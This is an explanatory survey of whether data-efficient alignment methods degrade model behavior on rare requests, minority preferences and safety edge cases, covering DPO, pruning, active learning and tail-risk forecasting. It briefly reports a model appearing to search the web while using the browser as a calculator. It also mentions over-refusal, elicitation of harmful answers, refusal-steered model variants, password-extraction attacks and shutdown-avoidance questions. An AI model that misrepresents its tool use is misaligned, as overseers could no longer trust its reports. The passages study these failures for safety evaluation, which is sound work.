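# Do data-efficient alignment methods lose behavior in rare and tail situations?

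## Preference labels, ways to use fewer of them, and what counts as the tail

Data-efficient alignment aims to make a language model behave as people want with fewer labeled examples, or fewer human labels, than the standard recipe uses. Most of these labels record which of two answers somebody preferred. Collecting them takes money and time. Several papers since 2024 report that a model trained on a tenth or less of a standard dataset scores as well as one trained on all of it. The score is usually an average over a set of test prompts, so it can stay steady while answers get worse for a few percent of requests or users, and a developer who looks only at the average will not notice.

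### From text predictor to assistant

A large language model is first trained to predict text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains that a model at this stage tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful ones, and that developers then use human judgments to change its behavior. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method for doing this, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

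OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, hired labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, labelers ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the one the labeler preferred. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any response. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. This step needed no new human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original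 GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to relate scores to labels. In it, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and gives a probability of one half when the scores are equal. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The reinforcement learning step also penalizes drift from the starting model, because the reward model is only accurate on text like its training data.

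In 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. Given any reward and a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, a formula gives the best possible language model. Turned around, the formula gives the reward in terms of the language model: $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the response is than it was under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. Putting this into Bradley-Terry yields the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

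$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\,]\big),\qquad s(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The shift $s(x,y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier a response has become since training began. The preferred response's shift minus the rejected one's is positive when the model has moved toward the label. The logistic function turns $\beta$ times this difference into a probability, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small. With a large $\beta$, a small difference is enough to make the loss small, so the model stays close to where it started. The loss is averaged over all $N$ pairs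 in the dataset.

Under this loss, pairs that the model ranks incorrectly change its parameters more than pairs it ranks correctly. But the loss is a plain average over pairs, so a rare kind of request that supplies one pair in a thousand supplies only one term in a thousand. Choosing a subset to train on determines which pairs are included in the average at all.

Researchers usually measure the finished model by its win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge, now often another language model, prefers its response to a reference response. For example, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, used the 805 test prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a popular benchmark, with reference responses from GPT-4 Turbo.

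### Why labels are costly

Comparing two answers properly means reading both. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a deliberately hard question about a document. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons take more than 1,100 hours. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports faster comparisons, at ten seconds to five minutes per pair and a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Even so, its team of fewer than 20 annotators completed only 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over about nine months.

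Commercial prices are higher. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is still being updated, Lambert (2025) puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. Labels work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a new model may need new labels.

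Spending more on annotation does not make people agree, either. When all of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators judged the same 100 items, their agreement was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness or fatigue and some from people wanting different things, but you can't tell which from a label alone.

### What the methods cut

Data pruning removes examples from a labeled dataset before training. A coreset is a small subset chosen to stand in for the whole dataset. Both save computation, but only after the labels have been bought. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) kept 10% of UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model rated the responses, and beat training on all of it by 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2. To choose that 10%, they needed every pair's label, an outside reward model, and a small model already trained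 with DPO on a random sample. Gao and colleagues' method trains six extra models, each on half of the labeled data, to rank the examples. In *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling*, Khera, Ghosh and Dutta (2024) used a method closer to a coreset, which started from a numerical representation of every prompt and response in the dataset. They trained with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. Results like these suggest that much of a dataset was redundant for the score in question, but they don't show which labels a team could have avoided buying.

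Active learning chooses which unlabeled examples to send for labeling. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the standard motive, which is that human preference labels are expensive and a well-chosen one should provide more information than one collected passively. The method needs a pool of prompts, candidate responses and a way to estimate which labels would be informative. Common approaches, which *CoAct* (2026) uses as baselines, favor prompts where the model's output is most uncertain or response pairs where its ranking is most uncertain. Active learning needs no labels in advance, but it relies on the uncertainty estimates of a half-trained model, which may be poor for the kinds of requests that were rare in its training. It can also be slow. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection took about 20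 times as long per training cycle as drawing pairs at random.

Another way to use fewer human labels is to replace them with AI labels. Lambert estimates that an AI judgment costs less than one cent. This approach does not necessarily reduce the number of training examples and may increase it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, while an automatic process curated tens of millions more. Methods often combine AI labeling with data selection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) actively selects response pairs and then has a language model label them, and *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) spends a limited human budget on selected comparisons and leaves the others to AI.

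In this case, a team needs to know beforehand where the AI judge agrees with people. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that the AI prefers a response and the probability that a human does, given the prompt and both responses. By that definition, a judge can be nearly unbiased on common requests and badly biased on a few rare ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. More data averages out the noise but does not reduce the bias.

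### Three kinds of tail

The tail consists of situations that are each rare in the data or in use. Three kinds matter here, and they are rare for different reasons.

One kind of tail case is the rare request. Suppose a user wants a bug fixed in a COBOL program, but the preference dataset has thousands of questions about Python and only four about COBOL. InstructGPT's reward model data was also uneven, with 45.6% of prompts requesting free text generation and 1.9% requesting that information be extracted from a text. But a model doesn't always fail on rare requests. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This was a qualitative check, so it shows that habits learned on common requests can carry over to rare ones, but not how often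 they do.

The tail also includes users with minority preferences. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that people often favor detailed answers, which tend to be long, so a user who wants two sentences is in the minority. This user's question may be ordinary and only the preferred answer unusual, so counting topics in the dataset would not reveal the problem. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) simulated a related conflict with film reviews, in which a majority wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted brevity. Training on a single reward for everyone produced text that pleased the majority but was wordier than the minority wanted, even though no labels had been cut. Minority preferences can also be lost before any training or pruning, when several annotators judge the same pair and a majority vote decides the label, which is one of the options Coyne describes.

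The remaining kind of tail situation is the safety edge case. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless but contains an alarming verb. Declining to answer it is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The opposite error is helping with a dangerous request that is worded innocently. Both errors occur near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, and a dataset can contain many plainly dangerous and plainly innocent questions but very few pairs close to that boundary.

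A case that is rare in the training data may be common in use, and the reverse. OpenAI took the customer prompts for InstructGPT from an interface for trying out its models and left out data from customers running them in production, so the training prompts would not necessarily match those in production. A public preference dataset may contain hardly any COBOL even though a bank's programmers use it every day, while a dataset built for safety training can be full of questions about weapons that few users ask. The model can learn less about a case when it is rare in the data, and people take longer to discover what the model learned badly when the case is rare in use, so behavior is easiest to lose without anyone noticing in cases that are rare in both.

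Rarity and difficulty are also different properties. Gao and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by how late in training a model learns to rank it correctly, and used the loss on held-out pairs as a substitute that takes less compute. Their definition doesn't refer to how often a kind of request occurs. Requests for poems about a goldfish are fairly common, but choosing between two decent ones can be hard, while a rare COBOL question may be easy if only one of the answers compiles. Difficulty also depends on the model, whereas the number of COBOL questions in a dataset does not. In their experiments, the best share of the data to keep, counting from the easiest pairs upward, rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Whether rules that discard difficult pairs also discard rare ones therefore has to be measured.

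### The question and the two comparisons it needs

Stated precisely, the question is this: at equal average score, is the model trained on fewer labels worse in the tail than the model trained on all of them? The condition of equal averages matters because a model that is worse everywhere will be worse in the tail too, and an ordinary benchmark would catch that. (When the smaller dataset gives a higher average, as Deng and colleagues report, the question becomes whether the tail fell while the average rose.)

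An answer needs two comparisons. One is with a model trained on the full dataset. The other is with a random baseline, a model trained on a subset of the same size drawn at random. If $T$ is some score on tail cases, the total loss splits exactly in two:

$$T_{\text{full}}-T_{\text{selected}}=(T_{\text{full}}-T_{\text{random}})+(T_{\text{random}}-T_{\text{selected}})$$

The first bracket is the loss from having fewer labels. The second is the loss from the selection rule, meaning the score and cutoff that decide which examples stay, and it is negative if the rule protects the tail better than random selection does. A low $T_{\text{full}}$ points to a separate failure that the full dataset would also produce, as with the wordy film reviews. Without the random baseline, we cannot tell whether the rule is harmful or the dataset is too small.

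*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) includes both the full dataset and a uniformly random subset among its baselines. Khera and colleagues also compare against the full dataset and a random subset. Using 10% of UltraFeedback, their method had a win rate of 25.2%, compared with 17.1% for random selection of the same amount. On a second dataset, of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, their method had a win rate of 84.9% with 3.5% of the data, compared with 78.7% for a random 10%. Because the amounts differ, the second gap combines the effect of the selection rule with the effect of the amount of data. All of these win rates cover whole test sets, so they do not show which prompts the gains came from.

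Comparing active selection with random selection also takes more than one random draw. Oh and colleagues gave both methods the same label budget and found almost no difference in win rate. But with Gemma-2B, a small model, and one of the safety judges, random selection changed accuracy on general benchmarks by −9.55 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.90, because some runs collapsed and others did not. Active selection changed it by +0.06 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.36. In that setting, a single random run could have made active selection look either useless or essential, depending on the seed. The gap was far smaller for the stronger models they tried.

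## What an average score hides, and how rare failures can be measured

A win rate over a whole test set is a weighted average of the win rates on different kinds of prompt. If group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the prompts and the model scores $S_g$ on that group, the average score is

$$\bar{S}=\sum_g w_g S_g,\qquad \sum_g w_g=1.$$

Suppose 2% of the prompts are questions about COBOL, and pruning reduces the share of acceptable answers to them from 80% to 50%. This lowers the average score by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. If answers to the other 98% of prompts improve by one point, that adds 0.98 points, so the pruned model's average is 0.38 points higher. With these shares, a one-point gain on all other prompts would offset a 49-point loss on COBOL.

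But these weights are specific to the test set. At a bank where 30% of requests are about COBOL, the same pruned model would score 8.3 points lower than the full-data model.

### Tuning on the average

One way to decide how much of the data to keep is to train on subsets of several sizes and choose the size with the best average score, as Gao and colleagues did on AlpacaEval 2. The invented numbers below show what that average can hide.

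| Share of data kept | Score on common requests (98%) | Score on COBOL (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.0 | 80 | 80.00 |
| 50% | 80.5 | 70 | 80.29 |
| 10% | 81.0 | 50 | 80.38 |

A developer who picks the size with the highest average, shown in the last column, keeps 10% of the data, which is the worst choice for COBOL. If the developer had fixed the size in advance, the choice could still have raised the average while hurting COBOL, but only by chance. Tuning searches for the highest average, and one way to raise the average is to drop pairs that only a small group needed. Each additional setting tuned this way, such as a cutoff on difficulty, gives the search another chance to find such a trade-off. This problem doesn't arise if the rare and common scores rise and fall together, as they might when a rule mostly removes mislabeled pairs, but the average alone doesn't show whether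 they do.

Tuning also makes the winning score look better than it is. If five sizes are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of 1.8 points, the best of the five will on average be about 2 points too high. (Using the same prompts for every size makes the errors overlap, which shrinks this effect.)

### What 805 prompts can show

If each of $n$ prompts counts as a win or a loss and the true win rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so at a win rate near 50% its standard error is about 1.8 points. That is three times the 0.6 points by which the COBOL failure lowers the average score.

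Looking at the COBOL prompts separately doesn't help much either, because they make up only 2% of the 805 prompts, or about 16. For a score near 50%, the standard error is 12.5 points, so a 95% interval extends about 25 points in each direction. Even the fall from 80% to 50%, or from about 13 good answers to 8, would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance if we treat the two models' results as independent.

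How many prompts would be enough? A standard approximation for comparing two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ gives, for each model,

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference (the power) at 80%. A researcher would need about 70,000 prompts per model to detect the 0.6-point drop in the average, from 80% to 79.4%, but only about 40 COBOL prompts to detect the 30-point drop within the group. A small test for a group that somebody has thought of therefore needs far fewer prompts than a general benchmark large enough to reveal the loss.

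Testing both models on the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because a prompt that is hard for both no longer adds noise to the difference between them. The formula accounts for variation from the choice of prompts, but not for variation between training runs or random subsets, which was very large in one of Oh and colleagues' settings.

### Sample sizes for rare failures

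Many safety failures are much rarer than bad COBOL answers, and a test may well contain none. If a model fails independently on each trial with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. Testing 300 prompts without a failure therefore only rules out rates above 1%. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 prompts without a failure.

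Showing that a rare failure has become more common is harder still. Suppose the full-data model helps with 1% of dangerous requests in some category and the reduced-data model helps with 2%. By the formula above, detecting this doubling with 80% power takes about 2,300 trials per model, in which we would expect 23 failures from the full-data model and 46 from the reduced-data model. If the category makes up 2% of a general prompt collection, a random sample would need 115,000 prompts to include that many relevant ones. Detecting a doubling from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 takes about 235,000 relevant trials per model.

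Large developers can reach such numbers by reusing real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted several kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers compared the rates with those they measured after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for how often the model used the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web, and it seems to have been wrong mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real one.

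With about 700,000 sampled items, Williams and colleagues estimated that they could count on detecting a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 0.003%. That is almost seven times the rate the rule of three would give, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behavior only once it had occurred ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviors at once. They also note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

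Researchers outside the company can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. To compare a full-data model with a reduced-data model, a team could have both continue the same WildChat conversations, but it would still need a separate test for any kind of request that is rare in WildChat.

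### Scores for the tail

Worst-group accuracy is $\min_g S_g$, the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) used worst-class accuracy, which treats each image class as a group, to study classifiers trained on pruned data. One pruning method had arguably the best average accuracy in two of the paper's settings but failed badly on its worst class.

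The measure only works for groups that somebody has labeled, and it ignores every group but one. It is also biased downward in small samples. Suppose 800 prompts are split into 50 groups of 16, and the true rate of acceptable answers is 80% in every group. About three times in four, at least one group would score 56% or lower by chance. The group that scores worst in one test therefore needs a second test on new prompts before anybody concludes that the model serves it badly. The minimum also has a drawback as a training target. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) explains that the model then learns only from the rewards of the worst-served group at each step.

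The gap between groups, $\max_g S_g-\min_g S_g$, and the standard deviation across groups, which Vysogorets and colleagues also report, both measure inequality. Either can improve while every group's score falls, so they are only informative alongside the scores themselves. For example, if two groups score 90% and 60% with the full dataset, and 70% and 55% after pruning, the gap has halved. The fairness index that Srewa and colleagues use has the same weakness, since it reaches its best value whenever all groups receive equal rewards, however low those are.

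Researchers can measure rare failures without group labels by averaging only the lowest scores, such as the bottom 5% of test cases. Finance uses the same idea, called conditional value at risk, to measure the average loss on the worst days. This average can reveal a decline in a group that nobody thought to name, but it requires graded scores. If answers only pass or fail and 20% of them fail, the worst 5% are all failures both before and after pruning, so the average stays at zero. The lowest scores also include the judge's mistakes and unlucky samples from a model that usually does better. The worst cases may also differ between models, so somebody has to read them to find out what changed.

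The most useful report on a data-efficient alignment method would probably give a score and uncertainty interval for each group named in advance, plus the average graded score on the worst cases to look for unexpected failures.

### When one answer per prompt is not enough

A chat model usually samples its words at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five small open models. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Early in the sampling,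 Llama had answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples per request it had answered more. The ranking of a full-data and a reduced-data model could also reverse with more samples, so a ranking based on one answer per prompt is weak evidence about rare harm.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues cut the cost with importance sampling, which draws answers from a model that fails more often and then corrects for having done so. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal. If $q$ is the probability that the unsafe version gives an answer $o_i$ to prompt $x$, $p$ is the probability that the original gives it, and $h$ is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others, the estimated chance of harm is

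$$\widehat{P}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(o_i\mid x)}{q(o_i\mid x)}\,h(o_i).$$

If the unsafe version gives an answer a thousand times as often as the original does, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer in the estimate. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, which anyone training a model on reduced data would have, and any errors the judge makes carry over into the estimates.

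The wording of a request can also change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most dangerous paraphrase. Testing a rare kind of request therefore requires many differently worded prompts and many answers to each.

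### Forecasting failures from a small test

Some failures are so harmful, and some models so widely used, that the worst prompt among millions matters most. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk from such prompts using a test that contains no failures. The method uses each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response sampled for that query shows the behavior of interest. A query that the model refused may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. These probabilities measure how close each query came to causing a failure, and the forecast extrapolates from the highest ones.

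The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each of $m$ test queries.
2. Convert each $p$ to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with $p$ and puts one in ten billion and one half on a manageable scale, at about −3.1 and 0.4.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. With 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 would reach the highest score and about one in 100 would reach the tenth highest.
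4. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
5. Extend the line to the planned number of queries. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is $-(\log n+b)/a$, which converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a broad range of distributions, the maximum of many draws approximately follows one of three known forms. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores lead to the Gumbel form, in which the logarithm of $S$ falls in a straight line at the highest scores. They support this assumption with a loose analogy to how a language model's loss improves with more training, but rely mainly on checking whether the forecasts are accurate.

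For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −11.5 and −6.9, so the logarithm is multiplied by 0.6 when the query is ten times rarer. The fitted line assumes that the same ratio holds for each further tenfold step. The next two logarithms are then −4.1 and −2.5, so one query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of at least 1.6%, and one in 100,000 at least 8%. The developer saw nothing above about 0.1% in the test, but should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to elicit the behavior about 8% of the time.

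From the extended line, Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

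Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results on 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their underlying base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores and estimated the extremes from it.

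The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the bell curve. The probabilities themselves ranged over many orders of magnitude, and 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% were that close. Straight-line forecasts of behavior frequency were typically off by a factor of about six, while the bell curve was off by a factor of several thousand. The bell curve also made the more dangerous error more often, underestimating worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

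The team also ran a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer would want to know. They sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of harmful information. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but the probabilities were much larger in this experiment, which leaves less room for large ratios between forecast and actual values. In cases where no test query had succeeded more than half the time but some later query did, the team correctly forecast that later result 75% of the time. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the instructions that set up the assistant.

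The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test. Extending the line to billions of queries is an extrapolation that the experiments could not test.

### Assumptions and later tests

The forecast assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, that the line stays straight beyond the highest test scores, and that the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out worst. Because the forecast uses only ten data points, a different sample of test queries can change it considerably.

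Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when these assumptions fail. They gave eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, real WildChat prompts marked toxic in the dataset, and measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict. However, Jones and colleagues always used more than 44 test prompts, and the first word of a reply is a crude measure of harm. In a separate analysis of a similar score on one small model, the forecast was on average too low from 1,000 test prompts but too high from 5,000 or 25,000, so a developer could not correct it by always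 adjusting in the same direction.

Missing a rare kind of query matters most for data-efficient alignment. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which users try to extract a password from a model, and made 0.32% of the prompts specially optimized attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, whereas a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the fitted line described only the ordinary attacks, and the forecast was far too low. Similarly, if a general test set contains no COBOL, extrapolating from its Python questions won't show how the model handles COBOL.

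Other work improves the inputs to the forecast. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer, so they don't need to specify a fixed harmful sentence. Their estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the highest risks among the remaining 70% well. This was much easier than forecasting a deployment a hundred times larger, and because the split was random, paraphrases of the same request probably ended up on both sides. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates of single-word events could also serve as inputs.

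Another way to measure rare failures is to work toward them in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) ran a batch of prompts, kept those with the most severe results, generated variations on them and repeated the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. They estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and they caution that the probabilities apply to that artificial distribution and do not estimate how often users would see the behavior.

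### Comparing a full-data and a reduced-data model

To apply the forecast to data-efficient alignment, a researcher would collect several hundred prompts from one type of tail situation, such as harmless questions with alarming words, and define the failure exactly, for example as a refusal. The full-data model, the model trained on selected data and the random baseline would each answer the same prompts many times. The researcher would then fit a line to each model's results and compare the failure probabilities that one prompt in 100,000 is expected to exceed.

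The slopes of the lines matter as much as the highest scores. Two models could both have a highest elicitation probability of 0.1% in a test of 1,000 prompts but differ in slope. Suppose each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of that probability by 0.6 for the full-data model, as in the example above, and by 0.5 for the reduced-data model. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would then be 8% for the full-data model and 18% for the reduced-data model.

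But two forecasts can differ because of forecasting error rather than a real difference between the models. Schwarzer and Niekum split this error into sampling noise, which behaves the same way for every model apart from its scale, and errors due to the shape of each model's tail. Training on less data could change that shape, and then the errors would not cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other. A careful comparison would check each model's fitted line against a held-out set at least ten times the size of the test, and repeat the fit with different test prompts.

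In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to predict which of two Claude models, one cheap and one expensive, would write the more effective harmful queries for a fixed budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100. This suggests that forecasts might detect a reduced-data model whose rare failures have become a hundred times more likely, but would not reliably detect a doubling.

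## What happens to rare cases when labels are cut at random

The simplest way to use fewer labels is to keep a random subset. Because no rule selects the examples, any damage to the tail comes only from having less data. A random subset keeps each kind of case at roughly its original share, and Oh and colleagues found that it is hard to beat on win rate. But each kind of case has fewer examples, and a rare kind may have none left.

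### The chance of missing a kind of case

Suppose a kind of case makes up a share $p$ of the data. The chance that it never appears among $n$ randomly drawn labels has the same form as the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials:

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np},$$

where $np$ is the expected number of examples. For a kind of case with a frequency of one in 10,000, such as questions about date formats in COBOL, this gives:

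| Labels | Expected examples | Chance of none | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 6 | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 15% |
| 6,000 | 0.6 | 55% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 9% |

This kind of case is almost certain to appear among 60,000 labels but more likely than not to be missing from 6,000. (If a team knows that its full dataset contains exactly six examples, a random tenth will miss all six with probability $0.9^6$, or 53%.) A kind of case that occurs once in 100 labels would almost certainly remain, since 6,000 labels would still include about 60 examples of it.

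Losing one kind of case this rare could change the average score by at most 0.01 points, but there may be many such kinds. If 1,000 kinds of request each occur once in 10,000 requests, together they make up a tenth of all requests. A dataset of 60,000 labels would miss two or three of these kinds. A dataset of 6,000 would miss about 550, which account for 5.5% of all requests. About 330 more would have a single example, so one careless label could teach the model the wrong behavior for the whole kind.

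### Feldman's long-tail theory

How much a missing example matters depends on whether the model could have learned the right behavior from the rest of the data. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) calculated the effect of a missing example when the model could not. Feldman wanted to explain why the best image classifiers fit nearly all their training examples, including odd and mislabeled ones.

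In Feldman's model, the data are a mixture of $N$ subpopulations. One subpopulation might be photographs of one bird species taken from one angle, and all its members have the same correct label. The learner starts with a rough distribution of frequencies, with a few common subpopulations and many rare ones, but has no information about which subpopulations are rare. It trains on $n$ examples and then labels new ones.

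When subpopulation frequencies have a long tail, many subpopulations appear exactly once in a dataset of $n$ examples. Some of these singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$, so learning the label of one helps with about $1/n$ of future cases. Others come from subpopulations so rare that they will probably never appear again. A learner can't tell the two kinds apart from a single example, so if it ignores all singletons, it also loses the useful ones.

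Feldman's theorem puts a price on this. For any learning algorithm $A$,

$$\text{err}(A)\;\ge\;\text{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}\big],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}.$$

Here $\text{err}(A)$ is the expected error on new cases, $\text{opt}$ is the lowest expected error any algorithm could achieve with the same data, and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The fraction weights $\alpha$ by that chance, so it gives the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared once. Each singleton the model gets wrong therefore adds $\tau_1$ to the error on new cases.

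Feldman's main example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. Getting every singleton wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the error. An algorithm that guesses among ten equally likely labels is right a tenth of the time, so the excess error is about 7 points, on top of a best achievable error of about 15%.

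The theorem covers every algorithm, including one that first discards a random 90% of its data. That algorithm has to guess the labels of nine in ten singletons and loses about 6.5 points as a result, not counting any further loss on subpopulations that appeared two or more times.

We can also calculate the whole effect of a smaller dataset. When the labels of unseen subpopulations are completely unpredictable and there are ten possible labels, the best achievable error is

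$$\text{opt}=0.9\sum_i \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)^n.$$

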